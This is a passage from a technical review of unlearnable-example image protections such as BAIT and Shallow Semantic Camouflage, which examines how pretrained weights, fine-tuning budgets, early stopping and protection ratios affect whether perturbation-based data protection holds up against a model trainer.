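| Robust error-minimising noise | 17.25% | 45.76% | 29.38% | 29.87% | 24.83% |
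| Autoregressive noise | 13.91% | 79.27% | 33.61% | 14.33% | 12.41% |
| SHR | 12.06% | 43.19% | 30.52% | 14.72% | 13.96% |

All five methods protect least when the first two blocks are frozen. The difference is largest for autoregressive noise, which removes 97% of the gain when the last two blocks are frozen but 14% when the first two are.

The networks in the column with no frozen blocks started from random weights, though they could be mistaken for pretrained networks with every weight free because the column appears in an analysis of fine-tuning. All five protected accuracies match, to the second decimal, the results for training from scratch in a later table, and the text describes the 18.47% as the result without pretrained parameters. This column therefore differs from the others in both starting weights and freezing. The paper does not report results for a pretrained network with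 every weight free. Li and colleagues tested that case, but neither group tested it on autoregressive noise.

The missing result can't be inferred from the neighbouring columns, because freezing weights can raise or lower accuracy. Li and colleagues froze one block at a time in an ImageNet ResNet-18. Compared with training every weight, freezing the first or second block raised the adversary's accuracy for several protections, while freezing the third or fourth lowered it. They attribute the drop to training having to change the early blocks when a later one is frozen, since the noise disrupts those early layers.

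Wang and colleagues' paper is also inconsistent about which layers the adversary does best to freeze. According to the text, they are the first convolution and the first block, but the best result in the table comes from freezing the first two blocks. The text gives the first convolution and first block as the default for the rest of the paper. However, the later results for all five methods are closer to the table's column for two frozen blocks, so the later experiments probably used that setting.

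### Why pretrained weights weaken protection

Li and colleagues explain their results as a competition between the shortcut and the real content of the picture. A randomly initialised network has learned neither, and the shortcut is easier to learn. A network with ImageNet weights already computes features that distinguish birds from ships, so training needs only a small adjustment to connect those features to the labels.

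To test this, they gradually replaced the four groups of layers in a pretrained ResNet-18 with random ones, until nothing pretrained was left. The adversary's accuracy fell steadily as more layers were replaced. A partly pretrained network therefore gets part of the benefit of pretraining.

They also measured how far the weights moved during training, by adding up the size of the change in every epoch (one pass through the data):

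$$v_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \|\Delta\theta_i\|_2$$

They divided each total by the largest of their six runs, so all the curves lie between 0 and 1. When training started from random weights, error-minimising noise kept the weights from moving much. When it started from ImageNet weights, the weights moved about as far on protected pictures as on clean ones. The group takes this as a sign that the network was learning real content, but a network could also move far while learning the noise. The learning curves are better evidence. Accuracy on clean test pictures rose together with accuracy on the protected training pictures, which would not happen if the network were learning only the noise.

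Pretrained features can have this effect even if they don't survive fine-tuning. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs, its accuracy on ImageNet was about 55 points lower, whether the CIFAR-10 images were clean or carried BAIT perturbations. The starting weights seem to matter mainly because they set the direction of the early training steps.

Wang and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism, which is that the early layers of a pretrained network filter out the noise. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the change in the output of the early layers $\Phi$ is roughly

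$$\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x) \approx \nabla_x\Phi(x)\cdot\delta$$

Two perturbations of the same size can therefore have very different effects, depending on how closely they match the patterns the layers respond to. Suppose a filter averages four neighbouring pixels. A perturbation of +8, +8, +8, +8 changes its output by 8, while +8, −8, +8, −8 leaves it unchanged. Real filters are more varied, but the frequency analysis in the paper suggests a similar mismatch between protective noise and pretrained early layers. These layers pick up broad, smooth variation well, and natural pictures have most of their energy there. Protective noise has relatively more of its energy in fine detail.

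To see how much of the noise gets through, Wang and colleagues measured the relative change in each layer's output, $\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|_2 / \|\Phi(x)\|_2$. In networks trained from scratch on protected pictures, the change grew from layer to layer. In pretrained networks with frozen early layers, it was small from the beginning and stayed small. (A comparison of clean and protected features layer by layer gave a matching result, though its main interest is for whether the information survives.)

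This comparison is flawed because the network trained from scratch had learned to detect the noise, while the frozen layers could not. The noise would probably look weaker in the frozen layers even if pretraining did no filtering. The paper does not include a control with early layers frozen at random values, which would separate the two explanations. If the protection still failed in that control, the cause would be that frozen layers cannot adapt to the noise, whereas if it held, the pretrained filters would explain the original failure.

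The paper does include an experiment that strengthens the supposed filter. During pretraining, Wang and colleagues attached small extra classifiers to the early layers to make them extract features that identify the class. They then fine-tuned the network on protected CIFAR-10. As they raised the weight of the extra classifiers from 1 to 7, accuracy rose from 66.47% to 80.57% with error-minimising noise and from 63.88% to 73.12% with autoregressive noise. This fits the filtering account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which early features that already separate the classes make the task easier with or without noise. Accuracy after fine-tuning on unprotected pictures at each weight would help to tell the two apart, but the paper doesn't report it.

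Filtering by frozen layers can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues froze no layers in their main tests and most protections still failed.

### BAIT: training the noise on the wrong label

If a pretrained network already recognises birds, noise designed to make bird pictures easier to label "bird" has little to do. Li and colleagues concluded that the owner should set the noise a harder task. Their method, BAIT (Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets), uses one perturbation $\delta^i$ for each class $i$ and solves

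$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_{\theta^*}(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i)\big], \qquad j\neq i$$

The constraint describes an adversary who trains on pictures that carry the perturbation of their own class. In the outer problem, a picture from class $i$ carries the perturbation of a different class $j$, and the owner wants the network to answer $j$. Each round of the algorithm approximates this in three steps:

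1. The program copies the surrogate and trains the copy for one step on protected pictures with their correct labels, as the adversary would.
2. It adds, for example, the ship perturbation to a picture of a bird, and adjusts the perturbation so that the copy becomes more likely to answer "ship".
3. It discards the copy, trains the surrogate itself for one step with the new perturbations and the correct labels, and starts the next round.

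A small generator network produces the perturbations, and each class's pattern is the average of the perturbations for its pictures. The wrong labels are used only in step 2. In the published data, a picture of a ship carries the ship perturbation and the label "ship", so the labels look normal. But the ship perturbation can now make a pretrained network classify a bird as a ship. When the adversary fine-tunes on pictures of ships that carry this perturbation, it predicts the label more strongly than the ship does.

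During the optimisation, the program first picks the wrong class to which the network assigns the highest probability, then a random wrong class, and finally the least likely one. With only the first stage, an ImageNet ResNet-18 reached 23.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding the second stage lowered this to 20.60%, and adding the third to 14.40%.

On the other three networks, accuracy on BAIT-protected CIFAR-10 was between 14.82% and 22.14%, where chance is 10%. On CIFAR-100, protection was less complete than the ResNet-18's 20.77% accuracy suggests. Chance there is 1% and the ceiling is 55.73%, so BAIT removed 64% of the gain over chance.

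BAIT differs from the older methods in its wrong-label objective and its use of a pretrained surrogate, and most of its strength comes from the objective. When Li and colleagues gave three older methods a pretrained surrogate, the adversary's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 74.46% to 56.08% for robust error-minimising noise, but only from 61.82% to 59.84% for ordinary error-minimising noise, and hardly at all for TUE. When they gave BAIT a random surrogate, the adversary reached 22.83% on CIFAR-100, only two percentage points more than with the pretrained one.

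These figures all apply to training sets in which every picture carries the perturbation, and BAIT does far worse when some pictures are clean. The 84.10% accuracy that BAIT reports for training on clean data is also low for CIFAR-10, which is related to the fine-tuning budget.

### Camouflage for the early layers

Wang and colleagues based their own remedy on the filtering account. If early layers block noise that does not resemble natural pictures, the owner should make noise that can pass through them. Their method, Shallow Semantic Camouflage, adds a penalty to the surrogate's training loss:

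$$\ell\big(f'(x+\delta),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\big\|\text{Gram}(g(x+\delta)) - \text{Gram}(g_{\text{ref}}(x))\big\|_F^2$$

Here $g$ is the early layers of the surrogate and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the early layers of a frozen reference network. A Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds together, which is a measure of texture. The penalty makes the surrogate's early layers respond to a protected picture much as the reference network responds to the clean one. The program then adjusts the perturbation to lower the loss of this restricted surrogate. Noise that depends on retraining the early layers no longer helps, so the optimisation has to find noise that acts through the later layers.

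A ResNet-18 with ImageNet starting weights and frozen early layers reached 32.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the new method protected the training data, and 46.88% with SHR, the best of the seven older methods compared. Across four networks and three datasets, accuracy averaged 32.06% with the new method and 45.95% with SHR.

The camouflage helps less when the adversary trains from scratch, because there are no pretrained early filters for it to disrupt. On Tiny-ImageNet, whose small images are more varied than CIFAR-10's, a network trained from scratch on camouflaged data reached 9.92% accuracy. Five of the seven older methods pushed accuracy lower, with NTGA lowest at 4.26%. The paper nevertheless calls its method the best in this setting.

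BAIT and Shallow Semantic Camouflage are designed for different adversaries. Li and colleagues mostly leave every weight free, while Wang and colleagues freeze the early layers, and neither group tests the other's method. Both papers test GUE, and an ImageNet ResNet-18 trained on GUE-protected CIFAR-10 reached 23.17% accuracy with every weight free in one and 55.29% with frozen early layers in the other. Li and colleagues also saw GUE's protection collapse when they froze the first block. BAIT stayed relatively effective when they froze a single early block, but they did not try freezing the first two together. Differences between laboratories also matter, because robust error-minimising noise showed the reverse pattern, with 74.46% accuracy when every weight was free and 50.42% when the early layers were frozen.

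### When owner and adversary share the same weights

BAIT's 14.40% comes from a white-box test, in which the owner's surrogate and the adversary's model both started as an ImageNet ResNet-18.

Wang and colleagues measured how much knowing the adversary's starting weights helps the owner. They generated noise with a surrogate that started from one set of ImageNet weights (V1), and tried ten combinations of trainable blocks. The adversary started from the same weights and trained only the last two blocks and the final layer. The best surrogate held the adversary to 28.19% accuracy. When the adversary started from other weights, including different ImageNet versions and a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose to 45% or more.

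Having the right weights did not guarantee a good result either. The other nine surrogates left the adversary with between 48.05% and 80.11% accuracy. Six of the ten did worse than ordinary error-minimising noise, which left 64.93% with the same blocks frozen, although the paper states that noise computed on pretrained weights consistently does better. Freezing the same blocks as the adversary gave 48.05%, while the surrogate that reached 28.19% froze only the first block. That surrogate was also the best of the ten against each of the other three adversaries, so luck is unlikely to explain its result.

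BAIT holds up better when the weights differ. Li and colleagues computed its noise with ImageNet weights and tested it on CIFAR-10 against networks pretrained on other data. Accuracy was 20.58% from CIFAR-100 weights and 9.75% from SVHN weights. On protected CIFAR-100, it was 22.89% from CIFAR-10 weights and 11.21% from SVHN weights. The table doesn't give accuracy on clean pictures for these networks, and SVHN weights may simply be a poor start for recognising animals and vehicles. The clean accuracies from the ImageNet tests can't be used instead, because the two sets of runs aren't comparable. On CIFAR-100, a network that started from SVHN weights reached 62.57% with error-minimising noise, while one that started from ImageNet weights reached only 55.73% on clean pictures.

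The group also tested noise from a ResNet-18 surrogate on other ImageNet-pretrained networks, including three vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. BAIT again protected better than the older methods. Protection was weaker on the transformers than on the convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, the transformers' accuracy with TUE stayed above 90%.

Researchers have studied the effect of changing the adversary's weights for longer in face recognition. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two versions of Fawkes on seven pretrained networks. The first version raised the error rate substantially on only one of them, the network that Fawkes had used as its surrogate. The second version caused a 100% error rate on its surrogate and also worked on several networks of similar age, but it failed on two newer ones. LowKey, a competing tool, worked on one of those two and failed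 on the other, a CLIP model that the group had fine-tuned on faces. The papers that introduce BAIT and Shallow Semantic Camouflage include no test against an adversary that starts from CLIP.

The same group found this pattern outside face recognition. Adversarial examples computed on leading ImageNet networks from 2015 fooled other networks of the time but had almost no effect on later ones. A tester can therefore compute the perturbations only with models released before a certain date and fine-tune only models released after it. This matches the photographer's situation more closely than choosing networks at random from the same period.

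### When pretraining has already covered the subject

Every class in CIFAR-10 is also a class in ImageNet, so an ImageNet network that the adversary fine-tunes on CIFAR-10 can already recognise cats and airplanes and mostly has to adapt to smaller pictures. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) raised this problem for research on private training, where the usual test was also to pretrain on public pictures and fine-tune on CIFAR-10. It questions whether such tests measure any learning from the private data.

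The extreme case is CLIP, which reportedly reaches 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without training on it. The best networks trained on CIFAR-10 reach about 99%, so the adversary has less than three points to gain. Perturbing the training pictures cannot take away the accuracy the adversary starts with, and a share of gain computed over so small a range would be too unstable to use.

Removing duplicates does not solve this, because a model can still learn what a cat looks like from other pictures of cats. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, searched its pretraining data for copies of pictures from 35 test datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and nine datasets had none that the search could detect. Tramèr and colleagues note that the distributions can overlap even when the datasets share no pictures.

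Li and colleagues reduced the overlap by picking 100 ImageNet classes at random for pretraining and 100 others for the adversary's task. A ResNet-18 pretrained on the first set and fine-tuned on protected pictures from the second reached 51.98% accuracy with error-minimising noise, 37.72% with GUE, between 59.00% and 59.44% with the other three older methods, and 24.22% with BAIT. BAIT's advantage therefore does not depend on shared classes. How much any of the methods protected is unclear, because this table doesn't give the accuracy from fine-tuning on unprotected pictures either.

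A split by class still leaves related subjects on both sides. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so two random sets of 100 should each contain around a dozen. A network that has learned to tell a beagle from a poodle has features that help it tell a collie from a pug. The split also cuts pretraining from 1,000 classes to 100, which could weaken the starting weights for reasons unrelated to overlap.

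A fairer comparison would keep the amount of pretraining fixed. The tester pretrains one network on the 100 unrelated classes and another on an equal number of pictures from the 100 protected classes, none of them among the protected pictures themselves. The tester then fine-tunes both networks on the same protected pictures and measures a separate clean ceiling and starting score for each. Any remaining difference in the share of gain removed comes from having seen the classes before.

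A result from Lu and colleagues suggests that overlap between the pretraining data and the protected data could make only a small difference. They pretrained a ResNet-18 without labels on the clean CIFAR-10 images, which is as much overlap as an adversary could have. Fine-tuning all its weights on images with error-minimising noise then gave 68.79% accuracy, against 66.05% when starting from ImageNet weights. However, the two networks differed in size, and the comparison has no case without overlap because ImageNet already covers all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

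Whether overlap with the pretraining data is a fault depends on what the test is for. ImageNet contains dozens of bird species, and a company that wants to recognise birds will choose weights pretrained on images of birds. To estimate the photographer's protection against that company, the tester should use the same weights and count only the improvement over their score before fine-tuning. A test of whether perturbations can stop a model from learning something new needs a subject that pretraining has barely covered. Tramèr and colleagues suggest medical images, giving the example of BASIC-L, a model pretrained on web pictures. Without fine-tuning, it scored 85.7% on ImageNet but only 59.6% on a medical dataset, just above random guessing.

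Even without any outside pictures, an adversary can make useful starting weights from the protected pictures themselves instead of using random ones. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* describes an experiment in which a network first learned features from CIFAR-10 without using the labels, and a linear classifier then tested those features. Error-minimising noise lowered accuracy by only 0.2% in this experiment, although it had lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 14.7% in ordinary training with labels.

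## The adversary's fine-tuning budget

BAIT's 14.40% is the accuracy of an adversary who fine-tunes at a single learning rate, 0.001. A company that badly wants the photographer's birds can try other rates, stop earlier, train fewer weights or pay for more computing. Its fine-tuning budget covers all of these:

- training steps, usually counted in epochs
- the learning rate, which sets the size of each step
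- trainable parameters, from a final layer or a small adapter up to the whole network
- the number of recipes it tries
- clean validation examples, meaning unaltered labelled pictures it can use to compare models
- computation, including any spent on cleaning the pictures first

A learning rate costs nothing in itself, but each extra rate the adversary tries costs another run.

### Protection as a curve

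Protection at budget $b$ is the best clean test accuracy that any recipe costing at most $b$ reaches on the protected data:

$$P(b) = \max_{r\,:\,c(r)\le b} A_{\text{prot}}(r)$$

A recipe $r$ is the whole procedure, including any search over settings and the choice of a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training). Its total cost is $c(r)$, and $A_{\text{prot}}(r)$ is its accuracy averaged over seeds. The owner wants $P(b)$ to be low. Applying the same formula to the original data gives $C(b)$, the clean ceiling at budget $b$.

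$P(b)$, the best accuracy an adversary can reach with fine-tuning budget $b$, cannot fall as $b$ grows, because an adversary with a larger budget can still use every recipe that fits a smaller one. A single accuracy measurement gives one point on this curve, and which of two protections is stronger can depend on the budget.

In *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained six networks from random weights on protected CIFAR-10. They reported accuracies and run times for seven training recipes, which is enough for a rough curve. The recipes include ordinary training, adversarial training, the augmentation method UEraser, and three versions of their own method, Progressive Staged Training. Each cell below shows the highest average accuracy among the recipes whose average run fits the time limit.

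| Protection | Up to 1 hour | Up to 2.5 hours | Up to 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 21.50% | 84.60% | 88.53% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 27.51% | 69.98% | 78.39% |
| Synthetic linear patterns | 16.50% | 82.55% | 82.57% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 22.42% | 70.94% | 70.94% |

Robust noise is the weakest of the four protections when the adversary has one hour per run, but the second strongest at four hours, where ordinary error-minimising noise is the weakest. Adversarial training took about five hours and did no better than the faster recipes on any row. These times exclude the search for a good recipe, so an adversary who does not know which one works would need longer.

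A tester can try only some of the possible recipes. A measured curve is therefore a lower bound on what an adversary could reach.

### Why the last epoch misleads

Many tests train for a fixed number of epochs (100 in Liu and colleagues' test) and score the final model. Dang and colleagues tracked accuracy during training and found that the final model can be much worse than an earlier one. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with robust noise, accuracy on the protected training pictures and on clean test pictures rose together at first. After the third epoch, training accuracy jumped and clean test accuracy dropped sharply. Two larger networks showed the same pattern on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

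A similar pattern was already known from training on wrong labels. *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks* (2023) explains that correctly labelled examples dominate the early gradients, so a network fits them first and the wrong labels later. Unlike wrong labels, however, protective noise is easy to fit. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) found that changing a single pixel can be enough to protect a picture, and argued that shortcuts take precedence over image content during training. If so, the network should have hardly any early phase in which it learns real content.

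Gradients measured by Liu and colleagues help to reconcile the two findings. If $L_c$ is the loss on clean pictures and $L_u$ the loss on protected ones, a small training step on protected pictures with learning rate $\eta$ changes the clean loss by about

$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_c \cdot \nabla L_u$$

The step helps on clean pictures when the two gradients point in similar directions, and hurts when they point in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues measured the cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the first epoch, it averaged −0.12 for error-minimising noise, 0.21 for synthetic linear patterns and 1.00 for autoregressive noise, where it stayed above 0.97 through the fourth epoch. By the tenth epoch, it was between −0.10 and 0.01 for all eight protections tested.

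A cosine near 1 suggests that the network has not yet learned to use the noise and responds to a protected picture as it does to the original. It does not prove that the network is learning anything useful, since a network that gives the same answer to every picture would also have similar gradients. Once the network learns the shortcut, it may well rely on it, but learning it can take from less than one epoch to about five. A tester who saves one checkpoint per epoch could miss the best one, so it makes sense to save several during the first epoch.

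Once the cosine is near zero, further training on the protected pictures should barely change clean accuracy. Most of the damage from training too long happens in the epochs just before that point.

### Progressive Staged Training

Early stopping keeps what the network learned before it came to rely on the shortcut. Dang and colleagues wanted the network to keep learning after that point. They had noticed that good early layers matter most. A network with its first two blocks frozen at weights from clean training did better on protected data than one with its last two blocks frozen that way.

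Their method needs an alarm for the moment when the network starts to rely on the noise. At the end of each epoch, the program takes the outputs of the second-to-last layer for a sample of protected pictures and reduces them to two dimensions. It then measures how tightly each class clusters and how far apart the classes are. A network that relies on a shortcut forms tight, well-separated clusters unusually early. If the score passes a threshold, the program goes back to the previous checkpoint and multiplies the learning rate of layer $i$ by

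$$\alpha_i = 1 - \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(\tfrac{i}{\beta\tau}-l\big)}$$

where $l$ is the number of layers, $\tau$ counts the alarms and $\beta$ sets how many layers each alarm affects. For a network with 20 layers and $\beta = 1/2$, the group's setting for CIFAR-10, the first alarm gives a factor of 0.00005 for layer 5, 0.5 for layer 10 and almost exactly 1 for layer 15. The algorithm also caps $\tau$, at 1 for this setting. On CIFAR-10, the method therefore amounts to training normally until the alarm, going back one epoch and nearly freezing the first half of the network. With the setting for CIFAR-100, it slows the first third of the layers and then the first two thirds.

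The full pipeline adds random colour changes and greyscale to this staged training, and then fine-tunes every layer with the same changes. These are the clean test accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training data | Ordinary training | Ordinary with colour changes | Staged only | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.41% | 93.20% | 82.43% | 93.79% |
| Error-minimising noise | 19.93% | 60.03% | 58.63% | 87.05% |
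| Robust noise | 21.86% | 55.62% | 82.11% | 78.86% |
| Robust noise computed against the staged method | 35.22% | 81.84% | 54.59% | 84.93% |

Staged training on images with robust noise comes within 0.3 points of its accuracy on clean images, so the noise barely affects this method. Staged training itself lowers accuracy on clean data by about ten points. On error-minimising noise, colour changes alone recover about as much accuracy as staging alone, and the pipeline reaches 87% by combining the two.

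In the last row, the owner knows about staged training and generates noise to defeat it. Accuracy with the staged method drops from 82% to 55%, but the new noise is much weaker against colour changes. The best accuracy in the row rises from 82.11% to 84.93%, so the owner has made the protection worse by the definition of $P(b)$.

The group concludes that its pipeline breaks all the leading protections, but this is too strong for larger images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet protected with error-minimising noise, a ResNet-18 reached 40.54% accuracy with the full pipeline and 50.05% with adversarial training, compared with 82.50% when trained on clean images.

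It is harder to tell how much accuracy simple early stopping would recover. Dang and colleagues tried eight standard remedies for overfitting on robust noise, including dropout and weight decay, and the best reached 28.12% accuracy. They did not try early stopping, although their learning curves peak early, which makes it the obvious candidate. They do not report the accuracy at that peak.

### What the adversary needs to pick a checkpoint

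The adversary needs clean labelled pictures, or a substitute for them, to choose when to stop training, just as they do to search for a training recipe. If they used held-out protected pictures to make that choice, they would tend to pick a late checkpoint.

The clustering alarm is such a substitute. On CIFAR-10, it uses 1,000 pictures from the protected training set and no clean ones. Its threshold and the value of $\beta$ must still be chosen, and Dang and colleagues report that 20 clean pictures are enough for this. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on 20 pictures is 9 points. Twenty pictures can therefore separate a setting that works from one that leaves the network at 20%, but they are too few to choose between the staged method and the full pipeline on robust noise, which differ by three points.

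Suppose a network has 45% accuracy at its early peak and 22% at the end. If the adversary scores each checkpoint on its own set of 20 clean pictures, the 23-point difference is 1.6 standard errors, and the worse checkpoint will sometimes score higher. Even a small company could label 100 bird pictures in an afternoon. With 100 pictures for each checkpoint, the difference is 3.5 standard errors, and the adversary will almost always choose correctly.

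Large validation sets raise a different problem, because the adversary could train on them. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their ImageNet ResNet-18 on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and reached 67.57% accuracy. If a test allows the adversary 5,000 clean images for choosing checkpoints, the results should also include the accuracy the adversary could reach by training on those images alone.

### Longer training from pretrained weights

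Dang and colleagues started from random weights. The closest newer test on pretrained models is by Li and colleagues, who plotted a learning curve for error-minimising noise. Clean test accuracy rose along with training accuracy and did not collapse, so longer training helps an adversary who starts from a pretrained model.

BAIT may behave differently. While Li and colleagues were generating its noise, the pretrained surrogate's accuracy on clean training pictures rose and then fell towards chance, while its accuracy on protected pictures kept rising. This resembles the rise and fall that Dang and colleagues saw, but BAIT's perturbations were still changing during this training, whereas an adversary trains on finished ones. The surrogate's curve is therefore only weak evidence that stopping early might help against BAIT.

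Any useful early phase is probably short. The network lost 55 points of ImageNet accuracy during fine-tuning, almost all of it in the first two epochs, with 41 points lost in the first epoch on BAIT-protected pictures and 36 on clean ones. An adversary who wants to use the pretrained features before they change would have to stop within the first epoch or use a lower learning rate. The 14.40% for BAIT is reported without the epoch at which it was measured, and a curve of clean accuracy by training step would be more informative.

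### Checking the adversary against the clean ceiling

A tester can check whether an adversary does well on clean data before trusting its low accuracy on protected data. BAIT's adversary does not do especially well on clean data. All the results below are for a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10.

| Source | Starting weights | Known settings | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | ImageNet | Learning rate 0.001, all weights free | 84.10% |
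| Wang and colleagues | Pretrained | 100 epochs, one or two blocks frozen | 90.54–95.37% |
| Liu and colleagues | Random | 100 epochs, learning rate 0.1, flips and crops | 92.11% |
| Liu and colleagues | Random | As above, without flips and crops | 83.93% |
| Dang and colleagues | Random | Learning rate 0.1, flips and crops | 92.41% |

A network pretrained on ImageNet should not finish eight points behind one trained from random weights, as it does on CIFAR-10. The gap also appears on CIFAR-100, where Li and colleagues got 55.73% from ImageNet weights and Liu and colleagues got 72.70% from random ones.

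The appendices do not give enough detail to identify the cause. Li and colleagues mention 60 epochs only in the experiment on forgetting ImageNet. If the main runs were equally long, training length is an unlikely explanation, because pretrained networks usually need fewer epochs than randomly initialised ones. The paper does not state which optimiser the adversary used, so it is unclear whether the learning rate of 0.001 was low. That rate is low for plain gradient descent but ordinary for Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

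It does not state the picture size or the basic augmentation either. Size could easily matter because the standard ImageNet ResNet-18 halves the width and height five times. A picture 224 pixels wide ends as a 7-by-7 grid of features, while a CIFAR-10 picture, which is 32 pixels wide, ends as a single point. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 pictures to 224 pixels wide avoids this but multiplies the number of pixels by 49.

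Missing augmentation could also explain the difference, since Liu and colleagues lost about eight points without flips and crops and ended almost exactly at BAIT's ceiling. But when Li and colleagues tried three other kinds of augmentation on clean data, accuracy stayed between 83.06% and 84.14%. If the network had been overfitting for lack of flips and crops, at least one of these would probably have helped. Image size or the optimiser settings therefore seem more likely explanations, though only new runs that change one setting at a time could confirm this.

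Raising the ceiling from 84.10% to 92.11% only changes BAIT's share of gain removed from 94% to 95%. The 14.40% on protected pictures is a bigger concern, because whatever holds the adversary back on clean pictures may also hold it back on protected ones. BAIT has been shown to work against one rather weak recipe. A stronger recipe might score higher on protected pictures, or it might learn the noise even faster.

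An adversary with a high clean ceiling may still be weak on protected data, so the tester needs to search for training recipes on the protected data as well as on clean data. Staged training reaches only 82.43% on clean pictures but gives the best result in the table for robust noise. A tester who chose recipes by clean accuracy would reject it and miss that result.

### How much the settings matter

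The main tests by Li, Wang and Liu and their colleagues each use one fixed training recipe. Several 2026 papers test a wider range of settings, all on language models and unprotected text. Their results can't show what would happen on protected data, but they suggest how wide a search should be.

The learning rate can determine whether data protection appears to work. *PACZero* (2026), which introduces a privacy-preserving way to fine-tune, tried four rates with a model of 1.3 billion parameters on SQuAD, a reading test. The scores were 33.78 at 0.00001, 52.02 at 0.00005, 59.07 at 0.0001 and 0.00 at 0.0005. A tester who used only the last rate on protected data would report perfect protection, whether or not the protection worked.

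In other cases the learning rate hardly matters. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) found the same results for LoRA at 0.0001 and 0.0003 on a 7-billion-parameter model, and little difference for full fine-tuning between 0.00001 and 0.0001. But these ranges are narrow. In *Ambient Discrete Diffusion* (2026), the best rate was around 0.001 for the smaller models and 0.00001 for another, so a rate borrowed from one model can be wrong for the next by a factor of 100. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tried more than 40 rates between 0.000001 and 0.01, but four or five, each three to ten times the one before, should be enough for most tests of protection, provided the tester extends the range whenever the best rate is at either end.

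The right number of epochs varies just as much. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models on 10,000 or 15,000 examples, and loss on held-out data began to rise after about two epochs. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) could repeat its data up to 64 times before the model overfitted. A fixed training length can therefore stop one adversary too early and another too late, even without protective noise.

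Training fewer parameters does not necessarily weaken the adversary. In *Post-Training Science*, low-rank adapters matched or beat full fine-tuning on the task when both were trained for the same number of epochs. Tests by Wang and colleagues showed that freezing the early layers often raises accuracy on protected pictures.

### A budget grid for a small evaluation

The grid below is for a test with a pretrained ResNet-18 and ten equally common classes. Times are in units of one ordinary fine-tuning run. The full staged pipeline is assumed to take 4.6 units, the ratio of average times that Dang and colleagues report on clean data. The accuracies are invented to show how to read the result.

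| Level | What the adversary may do | Clean validation pictures | Cost in runs | $P(b)$ | $C(b)$ | Share of gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One run, last epoch | 0 | 1 | 22% | 84% | 84% |
| 2 | The same run, best checkpoint | 200 | 1 | 41% | 85% | 59% |
| 3 | Four learning rates | 200 | 4 | 48% | 91% | 53% |
| 4 | Four learning rates, each with all weights free, early blocks frozen, or only the last layer free | 200 | 12 | 66% | 93% | 33% |
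| 5 | Level 4, plus colour changes on the two best settings and one run of the staged pipeline | 200 | 19 | 79% | 93% | 17% |

From level 2 on, the adversary chooses the best checkpoint of every run. The protection removes 84% of the gain at level 1 but only 17% at level 5, so the figure a paper reports depends on the level at which its testing stops.

The tester needs more training runs than the adversary. Searching once on protected data and once on clean data takes about 37 runs, since each level reuses the runs from the levels below it. The tester then retrains each winning recipe with five new seeds on both kinds of data and scores it on test pictures not used in the search. Levels 1 and 2 can share these runs, so retraining adds 40 runs if every winner is an ordinary recipe and 76 if the staged pipeline wins level 5 on both kinds of data. The total is about 77 to 113 runs.

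This comes to 59 to 86 hours at the average of 0.76 hours that Dang and colleagues report for an ordinary run. They had eight A100 GPUs and do not say how many each run used. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the evaluation would cost about $120 to $170 with one GPU per run, and eight times as much if each run needed all eight. A ResNet-18 should cost less, because the average includes much larger networks.

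If that takes too much compute, the tester should reduce the number of seeds before dropping any recipes. Going from five seeds to three usually adds about a point of uncertainty to each accuracy, while leaving out the one recipe that works can hide a 60-point difference.

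## The protection ratio

Nearly every accuracy quoted so far comes from a training set in which all the pictures are perturbed. *FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this common practice. This setup shows a protection at its strongest, and it suits an owner who controls a whole dataset, but not the photographer. If a company scrapes 500,000 bird pictures and only her 5,000 are perturbed, the protection ratio is 1%, and the company can learn about birds from the rest.

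### Counting by example, by class and by owner

A ratio of 1% can describe very different situations. Suppose the photographer's 5,000 pictures include all 300 pictures of a rare petrel that exist online, and the company scraped 2,000 photographers in total. She has then protected 1% of the examples, 0.05% of the owners, all of the petrels and hardly any of the sparrows. If class $k$ has $n_k$ pictures and $m_k$ of them are protected, then

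$$\text{ratio by example} = \frac{\sum_k m_k}{\sum_k n_k}, \qquad \text{ratio for class } k = \frac{m_k}{n_k}$$

The share of classes protected usually matters more than the share of examples protected. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures in each of its ten classes, so a tester can protect 10% of the examples by choosing either 500 random pictures from each class or every bird picture. Protecting random pictures barely changes accuracy, while protecting every bird picture can stop the model from recognising birds at all.

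In face recognition, each person is usually both a class and an owner. In the face test by Huang and colleagues, the protection ratio was 0.5% by owner but 100% within the class of each of the 50 protected people. If the test faces were spread evenly over people, the 70-point recognition gap between them and everyone else would lower overall accuracy by only 0.3 points, and a tester who reported only overall accuracy would have missed the effect.

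### Protecting one class completely

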